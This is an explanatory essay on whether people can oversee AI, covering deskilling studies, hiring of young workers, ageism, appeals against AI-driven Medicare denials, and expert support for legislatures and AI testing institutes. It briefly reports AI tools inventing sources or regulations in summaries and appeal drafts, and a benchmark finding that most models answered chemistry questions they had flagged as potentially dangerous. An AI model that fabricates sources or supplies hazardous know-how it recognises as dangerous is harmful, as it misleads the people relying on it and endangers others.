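If people learn to catch errors by doing the work themselves, AI that does the work for them could leave its future overseers less able to catch errors. An expert who stops practising may get worse, which researchers call deskilling. A beginner who relies on AI from the start may never develop the skill, which medical educators call never-skilling (*Process-Constituted Intelligence*, 2026).

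The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. After that, doctors there did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

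*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers had expected this experience to protect the doctors, but wrote that "even highly skilled practitioners can be influenced", according to The Hospitalist.

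Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, lists several reasons for caution. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones barely changed.

However, one difference between the patients should have raised the detection rate, not lowered it. Women made up 62 percent of patients before AI and 55 percent after, and doctors find adenomas more often in men. After adjusting for such differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were about 31 percent lower.

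The results of a Norwegian trial are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 31.9 percent of examinations at first, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. The rate for the six experienced doctors stayed close to 28 percent throughout. Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

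The two results are compatible, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work during a period when the same doctors were also using AI, while Pedersen and colleagues measured it after doctors had stopped using AI. Skill might fall while doctors use AI and recover once they stop. That would reassure a hospital planning for a power cut more than one that will use AI indefinitely. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest change, because some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

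The Norwegian figures also count against the idea that expertise simply grows with years of practice. The less experienced group, who were about 41 on average, found more polyps in every phase than the experienced group, who were about 51. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the less experienced doctors may have looked more carefully or overestimated the polyps' size. The groups also saw somewhat different patients, but earlier studies had also found that trainees detected more than consultants. These results suggest that a reviewer needs a solid base of practice, after which more years may add little. They don't show that a beginner could do as well, because all of these trainees were qualified doctors who had done at least 100 colonoscopies.

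### Whether beginners still learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the clearest experiment on learning. In it, 52 programmers worked on two tasks that required Trio, an unfamiliar library of code for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company that backed the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

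How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four participants who had it write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent. Two others, who had it write the code and then asked it how the code worked, averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked better questions.

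Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. A veteran learning something new with AI may therefore face the same problem as a beginner.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but doubts that they necessarily learn less overall, because someone who works faster gets through more tasks. If the quiz scores are a fair measure, each task taught the AI group about three quarters as much (50 ÷ 67), so they would have to do about a third more tasks to catch up. They finished a job of roughly 25 minutes only about two minutes faster, which is far too small a saving to fit in the extra tasks. Goedecke notes, though, that many of them retyped the AI's code by hand, and that the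 assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model even then. Today's coding agents might save enough time to make up the difference, but they also leave the programmer with less to do and perhaps less to learn. The trial didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later, because the quiz came straight after the task.

Other experiments also suggest that AI's effect on people's skills depends on how they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a trial in which students learned more from an AI tutor, and in less time, than in an active-learning class. The tutor's designers had made sure that students did the reasoning themselves.

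No one knows whether this adds up to a loss of skill across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why: experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't record what they learn.

### Where future experts will come from

Beginners can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to track between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations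 was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and remains when they leave out technology firms. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had also fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that economists are less sure than graduates that AI is to blame.

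The worry for oversight is that the jobs now disappearing are the ones where people learned to spot mistakes. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a senior developer credits his growth to years of "development grunt work". His startup now gives such tasks to AI and has measured no loss of productivity. This is a sensible decision for the startup, but if every firm makes it, nobody will train the next generation of reviewers.

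*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that using AI to do junior work and support expert judgment is purely beneficial as long as the number of experts stays the same. But juniors become experts partly by working alongside good mentors, so when the best firms hire fewer juniors, the supply of expertise can shrink later. Some graduates may find work at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but this would only partly offset the loss if the mentoring there is worse.

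If the worry is right, today's older caseworkers, doctors and engineers have an advantage in overseeing AI because they learned their jobs before AI could do them. That would be a cohort effect, so people who are 60 in 2060 might not share it. The argument applies much less to legislators, who rarely check individual outputs and can be senior without any experience in the field they regulate.

### Four reviewers of one claim

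Suppose an AI tool summarizes a benefit claim and recommends that the agency reject it. The summary treats a single back payment as monthly income and quotes a letter from the claimant's landlord that isn't in the file. The table illustrates, without measured data, what four hypothetical reviewers would probably catch and miss if each had ten minutes.

| Reviewer | AI fluency | Domain expertise | Probably catches | Probably misses |
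|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran caseworker who avoids AI | Low | High | The back payment, because she has seen many | The letter, because it sounds like every other landlord's letter |
| Recent graduate who uses chatbots daily | High | Low | The letter, because he knows that AI invents sources and looks for it | The back payment, because the sum is correct and he doesn't know the rule |
| Veteran caseworker who uses AI daily | High | High | Both | Either one, if the tool has been right for months and she has stopped checking |
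| New temporary worker who has never used AI | Low | Low | Neither, unless something looks odd | Both |

All four would probably miss an error that shows up only across hundreds of claims.

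## The view that older people are shut out, and who manages to contest AI decisions

Critics of an aging Congress worry about older people who have power over AI, whereas researchers who study digital ageism worry about those who are subject to it. These researchers argue that the people who build AI, collect its data and write its ethics guidelines leave older people out, and that calling older people incapable makes their exclusion look like their own fault. Both complaints can be true, because people of the same age, such as an 80-year-old senator and an 80-year-old in a nursing home, may otherwise have little in common.

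### How exclusion reinforces itself

Chu, Nyrup and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Ageism*, define the term as age bias in technology such as AI. They describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers assume that older people are unhealthy and bad with technology.
2. They leave older people out of research and testing, and most of what they do build for them manages illness.
3. Healthy older people find little that interests them, so they use the technology less.
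4. The data that companies collect therefore leave older people out, or describe mainly those who are ill.
5. New systems learn from these data, and the results seem to confirm what designers assumed.

A healthy 75-year-old who wants help planning a trip might find that the products aimed at her are fall detectors and pill reminders. She ignores them, and the companies conclude that people her age don't like technology.

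Some evidence supports individual links in this cycle. Chu and colleagues cite research on software that rates the tone of a text. The software was 66 percent more likely to score a sentence as positive if it contained "young" than if the same sentence contained "old". They also searched 146 documents on AI ethics. Only 34 mentioned bias against older people, and only 12 said anything more specific about it. But the software predates today's chatbots, and an ethics document can omit age without any AI system treating older people badly. The researchers propose the full cycle as a model and did not measure it.

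In *AI ageism*, Stypinska (2022) divides the problem into five forms: biased data and algorithms, prejudice among the people who work on AI, the absence of old age from public debate about AI, systems that harm some age groups more than others, and the exclusion of older people as users. A course in using chatbots would address only part of the last form.

In a 2022 policy brief on ageism in AI for health, the World Health Organization expressed concern, Stypinska reports, that AI could perpetuate existing ageism and worsen the care older people receive. The brief recommends designing systems together with older people, hiring data scientists of different ages and collecting data from all age groups. It also calls for older people to have the right to contest AI decisions about them, which few other proposals for including older people mention.

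Chu and colleagues object most strongly to the idea that older people are all alike, in decline and in need of younger people's guidance. They cite evidence that people who come to believe such stereotypes can do worse on memory and other mental tasks. If so, the belief that older people can't cope with technology may cause some of the incompetence that seems to justify it. *Self-worth systems in aging societies* likewise argues that older people can learn to use technology, but that many systems are designed without considering them. It cites a review that found that designers involve older people less than the designers' own ideals require.

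### Gaps in skill, whatever their cause

Older people know less about AI, though exclusion may explain why. Stypinska describes a representative Norwegian survey, from before ChatGPT, that asked people how aware they were of the algorithms behind search engines and online platforms. The share with no awareness was 15 percent among people in their thirties, 61 percent among those in their sixties and 74 percent among those over 70. *The Role of AI in Improving Digital Wellness Among Older Adults* cites a review that found many older people lacked the skills to navigate digital health services.

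Stypinska reads the Norwegian figures as evidence of exclusion, but someone who doubts that older people can oversee AI could cite the same figures. The survey measured awareness but not its causes, so it can't show who is right.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If older people know less because they have had no reason to learn, a course might be enough. If designers have built systems that older people find hard to use, redesigning them would help more. But neither remedy would come in time for a patient who has until noon tomorrow to appeal.

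### Five steps to a successful challenge

A person usually has to get through five steps to contest an AI decision. Stewart's list of breakdowns in the loan example mostly covers what institutions fail to provide. The table adds the claimant's side.

| Step | What can stop an older claimant |
|---|---|
| Learn that AI played a part | Low AI literacy; a letter that doesn't mention AI |
| Suspect an error | Low AI literacy; too much trust in the system; being too ill to question it |
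| Find the procedure | No internet access; confusing terms; nobody to ask |
| Gather evidence | Poor health; no doctor with time to write a letter; a company that keeps its methods secret |
| Persist | Poor health; cost; death before a decision |

AI literacy helps mainly with the first two steps, and sometimes not even with those. Chu and colleagues mention lawsuits over employers' use of software to keep job advertisements from people over 40. A 55-year-old who never sees an advertisement has no decision to appeal, even if she knows a lot about targeting algorithms.

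People differ in how ready they are to doubt an AI decision. *Older Americans are using AI* (Brewer, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans over 50. Only half were confident that they could tell when AI-generated content was wrong, and people with more education were more confident. Those in worse physical or mental health were less likely to trust such content, so the people quickest to suspect an error may be the least able to act on it. The survey had no younger comparison group, so it doesn't show that older people are worse at spotting errors, and confidence is a poor measure of skill.

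Finding the procedure can be hard at any age. A quarter of insured American adults told KFF, a health policy research organization, that they had trouble with terms their insurer uses. Seifert (2026), in *Generative AI in aging societies*, notes that generative AI increasingly handles people's first contact with organizations, so a claimant trying to complain may reach an AI first. This could help people who find forms difficult, but it could also prevent those who need to speak to a person from complaining.

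People can sometimes contest an AI decision without knowing that AI was involved. For example, a patient whose insurer stops paying for care can appeal on the ground that she still needs it, and for that she needs a doctor's letter.

### Medicare Advantage and nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Private companies run a version of it called Medicare Advantage, which had 33 million members in 2024. These companies require prior authorization for many expensive services, meaning the company must agree to pay before the patient gets the care.

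The best-known dispute over AI in these plans concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought. The tool estimates how many days of further care a patient leaving hospital needs by comparing them with about six million earlier patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry.

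Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued, alleging that the company had used a tool called nH Predict instead of doctors' judgment to deny care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarizes reporting by the news outlet STAT that internal documents set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the tool's estimate.

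UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that staff use the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow government criteria and the terms of the plan. No court has decided which account is right.

If the plaintiffs' account is correct, the tool drew on data from millions of patients, presumably most of them old, and the harm came from holding individuals to an estimate based on other people. This fits Chu and colleagues' complaint that older people are treated as all alike better than it fits their complaint about missing data.

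Most of the plaintiffs' claims under state law failed because federal law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on the wording of UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. A patient who read those documents carefully would have had no reason to suspect an algorithm, so in this case more knowledge of AI might not have helped even with the first step.

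Evidence was also hard to get. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and to name the members of its internal AI review board (*Order*, 2026). The company can withhold the tool's source code, rules and data because the judge was not persuaded that they bear on the contract claims. The plaintiffs needed three law firms and more than two years to get this far, and a patient appealing alone could hardly do the same.

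The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show whether the increase came from the tool or from other changes the company may have made.

Keeping the case going has been the hardest step for the patients themselves. Carol Clemens died in January 2026 and William Hull in February, while the suit was pending. In July their lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) so that relatives could continue their claims. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists eight plaintiffs. Five are now the estates of patients who have died, one is the trustee of a family trust, and only two are people suing in their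 own names.

The court has not yet decided whether to certify a class, which would let the plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for requesting certification and a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. In September, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), the judge extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts by a month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. A trial would therefore begin at least five and a half years after Lokken's injury.

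A similar suit against Humana, which also used nH Predict, is no further along. The plaintiffs told the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky in May 2026 that they needed more time before seeking class certification, according to the court's *Order* (2026).

### How many wrong denials stand

Both complaints allege that patients won about 90 percent of appeals against nH Predict denials, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders ever appeal. Social media posts call the first figure a "90% error rate". As Potter explains, it is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, so it does not directly measure errors among the denials that went unchallenged.

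KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole, based on data that insurers must submit to the government, but they don't separate decisions made with AI from others. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

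That comes to about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. Some 3.63 million denials went unchallenged. The number of these that an appeal would have reversed is

4.1 million × (1 − 0.115) × e

where e is the share of unchallenged denials that would have failed on appeal. Nobody knows e, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed value of e | Reversible denials left standing in 2024 |
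|---|---|
| 80.7%, the same as for appealed denials | 2.9 million |
| 40%, about half as high | 1.5 million |
| 10.5% | 380,000, as many as appeals reversed |

The figure in the first row is probably too high. People are more likely to appeal when the care matters a great deal, when the case looks strong and when a doctor is willing to help, so the appealed denials were probably wrong more often than other denials. About a quarter of denials were only partial, such as approval for 10 therapy sessions out of 14, and many patients may have decided that the rest wasn't worth an appeal. Some doctors may have sent in a new request with better paperwork, which would correct a denial without an appeal.

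Other patients with strong cases never appeal because they are too ill, have nobody to help them, or die first. This pushes e in the other direction, particularly for the patients who most need care.

KFF's figures show signs of both effects. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 1.5 percent of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6 percent of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent. We would expect this pattern if people who rarely appeal choose their strongest cases. But among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser Permanente had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6 percent) and the lowest success rate (51 percent). Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals, so its denials may differ from other insurers' for reasons unrelated to who appeals.

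A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the appeal may have supplied documents missing from the first request. This hardly matters to a patient who needed the care, but a regulator who wants to know whether an algorithm is at fault would have to separate these cases from the insurer's mistakes.

Even with these reservations, e needs to be only a little above one in ten for uncorrected denials to outnumber corrected ones. I find it hard to believe e is lower than that when four in five appeals succeed, but the figures don't rule it out.

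KFF's figures also can't be used to work out how often nH Predict is wrong. They cover requests for approval in advance, whereas Lokken's dispute was about a stay already under way. The alleged appeal rate of 0.2 percent of policyholders is far below KFF's 11.5 percent, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

### Whether age explains who appeals

Several of KFF's figures suggest that old age is not the reason few people appeal. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, without a comparable change in members' ages. In 2024 it ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS, although most Medicare Advantage members at both companies are over 65. Differences in the insurer, the service or the doctor's office probably explain more of that range than age does.

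Younger people rarely appeal, either. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares the largest Medicare Advantage insurers with those in Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. Most Medicaid and marketplace members are under 65. Denials are rarely appealed in any of the three, but in 2025 appeals against standard denials succeeded 67 percent of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid and 43 percent in the marketplaces.

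Older people aren't necessarily better at appealing. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programs. A government inspector has suggested that this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully. Because a tired patient doesn't have to request the second review, the rule can also reduce how much persistence an appeal takes.

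Working-age people have also struggled to contest automated decisions outside health care. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' earnings by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, mostly of working age. Many paid debts they didn't owe. The government conceded that the method was unlawful only in late 2019, in a test case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for a woman in her thirties. She was probably more comfortable with computers than most pensioners, but she succeeded because she had lawyers.

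None of these comparisons isolates age. Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for each government contract, so KFF's figures can't show whether an 85-year-old is less likely to appeal than a 66-year-old with the same illness and denial. Comparing such patients would be a much better test than comparing whole programs, whose members also differ in income, health and the care they need.

### Relatives, advocates and chatbots

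Many older people who contest a decision don't do it alone. In its answer in the Lokken case, UnitedHealth states that appeals were submitted on Lokken's behalf. When a plan stops paying for a stay in a nursing facility, the patient usually gets at least two days' notice and has until noon on the day before coverage ends to request a fast review. Someone recovering from a broken leg may sleep through much of that time, but a relative can call to make the request. Free counselors from the federally funded State Health Insurance Assistance Programs can also explain how to appeal.

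Some patients have less of this help than others. A patient with no close relatives has to find a counselor before the deadline, perhaps without internet access. Lokken's family could also pay for his care while they disputed the decision. A family without savings might have had to take him home, even with an equally strong case.

Chatbots could help with several of the steps by translating a denial letter into plain English, suggesting which rule the insurer may have broken and drafting an appeal. Companies such as Claimable and Counterforce Health already offer AI tools for writing health insurance appeals. Some older people are comfortable with similar uses. Ko, Nanayakkara and Huff (2025), in *We need to avail ourselves of [GenAI] to enhance knowledge distribution*, studied 12 people aged 75 and over at an assisted living center. One of them used AI to explain a doctor's diagnosis and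 ask about treatment. A retired eye doctor in the group checked a chatbot's advice on dry eyes and found that it matched what he would have told a patient.

These 12 are not typical, since nine had a master's degree or a doctorate. The study was also about learning to use AI, not appealing decisions. In the Pew survey, fewer than a quarter of Americans aged 65 and over used chatbots. Those who do use them have the same problem as the veteran caseworker who avoids AI, because an invented rule in a draft appeal may look as convincing as a real one. The retired eye doctor could check the answer about dry eyes, but he might not notice a made-up Medicare regulation.

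A relative or counselor could use the chatbot for the patient, so the patient's own AI fluency may not matter much. If help of any kind raised the Medicare Advantage appeal rate from 11.5 to 20 percent, about the current rate among CVS's members, there would be some 350,000 more appeals a year. The extra cases would probably be weaker than current ones, but even if only half succeeded, about 175,000 more denials would be reversed.

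AI will probably decide more of these cases. In January 2026 the US government began a trial of AI and similar technology for prior authorization in traditional Medicare, covering selected services in six states. Patients there will need a way to challenge a mistake whether or not they know an algorithm contributed to it.

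## The view that organizations oversee AI, not individuals

Some people who study legislatures think lawmakers can oversee technology they don't understand if they have expert help, much as a patient with a good counselor can win an insurance appeal without knowing what an algorithm is. A senator who votes on nuclear safety doesn't need to understand reactor physics, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs more than 2,000 people, many of whom do, and keeps inspectors at every working plant. By this reasoning, a 75-year-old minister who has never used a chatbot can govern AI well if the people around her understand it and she knows how to use their advice.

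Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that a legislature consists of amateurs. In a democracy, voters are supposed to elect people from many backgrounds, so few members will know much about any one technology. Kosar sees AI as the latest version of the old problem of giving these amateurs professional support.

This view holds only if non-experts can tell good advice from bad. The expert organizations must also exist and have enough staff and influence to be effective.

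### How a non-expert can learn from experts

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins modelled how voters who know little can learn from people who may be lying. The model fits just as well for a legislator who has to choose between two options and is told by an adviser that one is "better" or "worse" than the other. She isn't sure what he knows or wants. She may learn something true, be deceived, or ignore him and learn nothing.

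The adviser persuades her only if she believes, rightly or wrongly, that he knows the subject and wants what she wants. But Lupia and McCubbins argue that outside forces can make up for doubts about his motives: a chance that someone will verify what he says, a penalty for lying, or visible effort or expense on his part in giving the advice. For example, a company that pays for a year-long public trial of its product probably expects the product to do well.

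Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why such forces help. Suppose the committee chair in the fraud-detection example hears an adviser say that the system works:

new odds that it works = old odds × (chance he would say so if it works ÷ chance he would say so if it doesn't)

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that she starts out 50 percent sure.

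| Who says that the system works | Chance of saying so if it works | Chance of saying so if it doesn't | Her new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, in a private briefing | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| The vendor, under oath, with the contract at stake if the claim is false | 100% | 30% | 77% |
| A claimants' group that nearly always opposes such systems | 20% | 2% | 91% |

The private briefing is almost worthless because the vendor would say the same thing whatever the truth. The penalty makes the vendor's word useful, even though the chair knows no more about AI than before. The claimants' group is biased too, but its rare praise is the best evidence of the three. A non-expert can therefore learn a lot from biased advisers if she knows how they are biased.

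Competing advisers help an overseer only if they want different things, because then each has a reason to point out the others' mistakes. If five AI companies all oppose a rule, she learns little more from them than she would from one.

People can also learn from a speaker whose interests oppose theirs by watching him address an audience that shares his interests, according to adambrown.info's reading notes on the book. For example, a legislator who distrusts a vendor's testimony could read what the vendor tells its shareholders about the risks of its products. Securities law punishes false statements to shareholders, which gives her another reason to trust them.

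### When two advisers disagree

Suppose the chair must decide whether to suspend the fraud detector. The vendor's chief engineer testifies that 5 percent of its flags are wrong, and a researcher from the claimants' group puts the figure at 40 percent. Both bring charts that she can't follow. Splitting the difference would be a mistake, because the truth needn't lie in the middle, and advisers who expected her to do it would exaggerate. She could instead proceed like this:

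1. She asks what each of them counts as a wrong flag. The engineer counts a flag as right if the file contains any discrepancy, even an old phone number. The researcher counts it as right only if the agency overpaid the claimant. She chooses the second definition, because the agency bought the system to find overpayments.
2. She asks both to predict in writing how many of 200 randomly chosen flags would be wrong by that definition. The engineer, more cautious now, says 20. The researcher says 80.
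3. The state auditor draws the sample, so that neither side can pick the cases. Experienced caseworkers then go through each file in full without knowing the predictions.
4. They find 58 wrong flags, or 29 percent.

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 200), or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 23 and 35 percent. Both advisers were wrong, and the engineer was further off. If the system flags 10,000 claims a year, the agency is investigating about 2,900 people it hasn't overpaid. Whether finding the other 7,100 justifies those investigations is a political question, and the chair can answer it as well as any engineer.

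She got this far without knowing how the system works, but she had to think of the question in step 1. A chair who accepted the engineer's definition could have run the same audit and found hardly any errors. She would also need someone to warn her about the audit's limits. It covers only flagged claims, so it doesn't measure how many overpayments the system misses. And if only 20 of the 200 flags concern claimants over 65, the margin of error for that group is about 20 percentage points, too wide to tell whether the system treats them worse.

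### Technology offices for legislatures

Until 1995, Congress could take questions like these to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, with approval from a board of a dozen legislators balanced between the parties. OTA had 143 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year when Congress closed it as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

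OTA could contradict claims that few legislators were able to check. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who judged a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Defense Department demanded that OTA withdraw the paper. OTA asked outside experts to review it and did not withdraw it. But some Republicans took reports like this as a sign that OTA leaned toward the Democrats, which probably made the office easier to close. Lupia and McCubbins's model would predict this problem, because in their model an adviser can't persuade people who think he is working for the other side, however much he knows.

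Congress has rebuilt part of this capacity at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 with 49 staff. The team now has more than 100, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program*. Kosar calls it "better than nothing". Dodaro (2025), then head of GAO, told senators that the team had given Congress over 90 technical consultations in a year, or about one for every six members. GAO as a whole is shrinking. For fiscal 2027, it has requested $860 million and 3,210 full-time posts, about 10 percent fewer posts than at the end of fiscal 2024.

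OTA's last budget would be about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. Kosar points out that this is tiny next to federal spending, but voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians ask for more.

Fellowships fill some of the gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. Critics say such programs are often too close to the technology industry. Kosar welcomes the fellowships but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it "can just hire". Fellows tend to stay for only a year or two, so an office can lose its one AI expert while it is still working on a bill.

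Germany never closed its equivalent of OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched. The argument that organizations make up for what individuals don't know is weakest for American state legislatures. Lawmakers in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer, and most state lawmakers have far less staff support than a member of Congress.

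None of this proves that expert offices lead to better laws. Congress changed in many other ways after 1995, so comparing its work before and after can't isolate the effect of losing OTA.

### Institutes that test AI models

OTA mostly reviewed other people's research, whereas two newer government bodies test AI models themselves. They are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

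| | Works for | Staff | Funding | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, at its closure | Congress | 143 | $22 million a year | None |
| GAO technology team | Congress | Over 100 | Part of GAO's budget | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK ministers | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million a year | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US center | Commerce Department | Less than a third of the UK institute's | $10 million a year, plus a loan | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |

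The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to what this view requires. It says it gets access to leading models before their release, and the government exempts it from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it can compete for talent. The UK's science department reported in its annual accounts that the institute has tested more than 30 models (DSIT, 2026). In October, the Treasury promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

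Its experts also have access to decision-makers. In July a minister said the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Its directors write directly to the prime minister, as in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

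But the institute can't stop a company from releasing a model. In a parliamentary exchange published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a questioner asked the government to give the institute that power by law. The minister replied that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch, and that the government had then advised companies on how to protect themselves. This work is useful, but it depends on developers continuing to cooperate.

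The US center shows how little expertise can achieve without influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, describes a center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and about $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year loan. When the administration restricted Mythos and Fable, the center appears to have tested the technology only days before it went offline. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and the center's tests seem to have had little effect on it.

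The center's position has since become less secure. In April the White House removed the center's new director after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the center still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Some people hope working closer to the president will bring the center more money and attention, while others fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

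A more immediate problem for Congress is that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. An expert body can advise a president in private, but legislators can't use unpublished results and outsiders can't check them. That same month, a House committee passed a bill that would write the center into law, which would make it harder to sideline (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would also raise the center's funding to $20 million.

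The center also borrows expertise from industry. It worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, to produce 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and Scale contributed its skill in designing tests. Scale keeps the questions out of models' training data so that developers can't prepare their models for them. In trials on about 30 models, the models usually answered even the questions they had recognized as potentially dangerous. A legislator can understand that result without knowing any chemistry, but she should also know that Meta, which develops AI models itself, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025.

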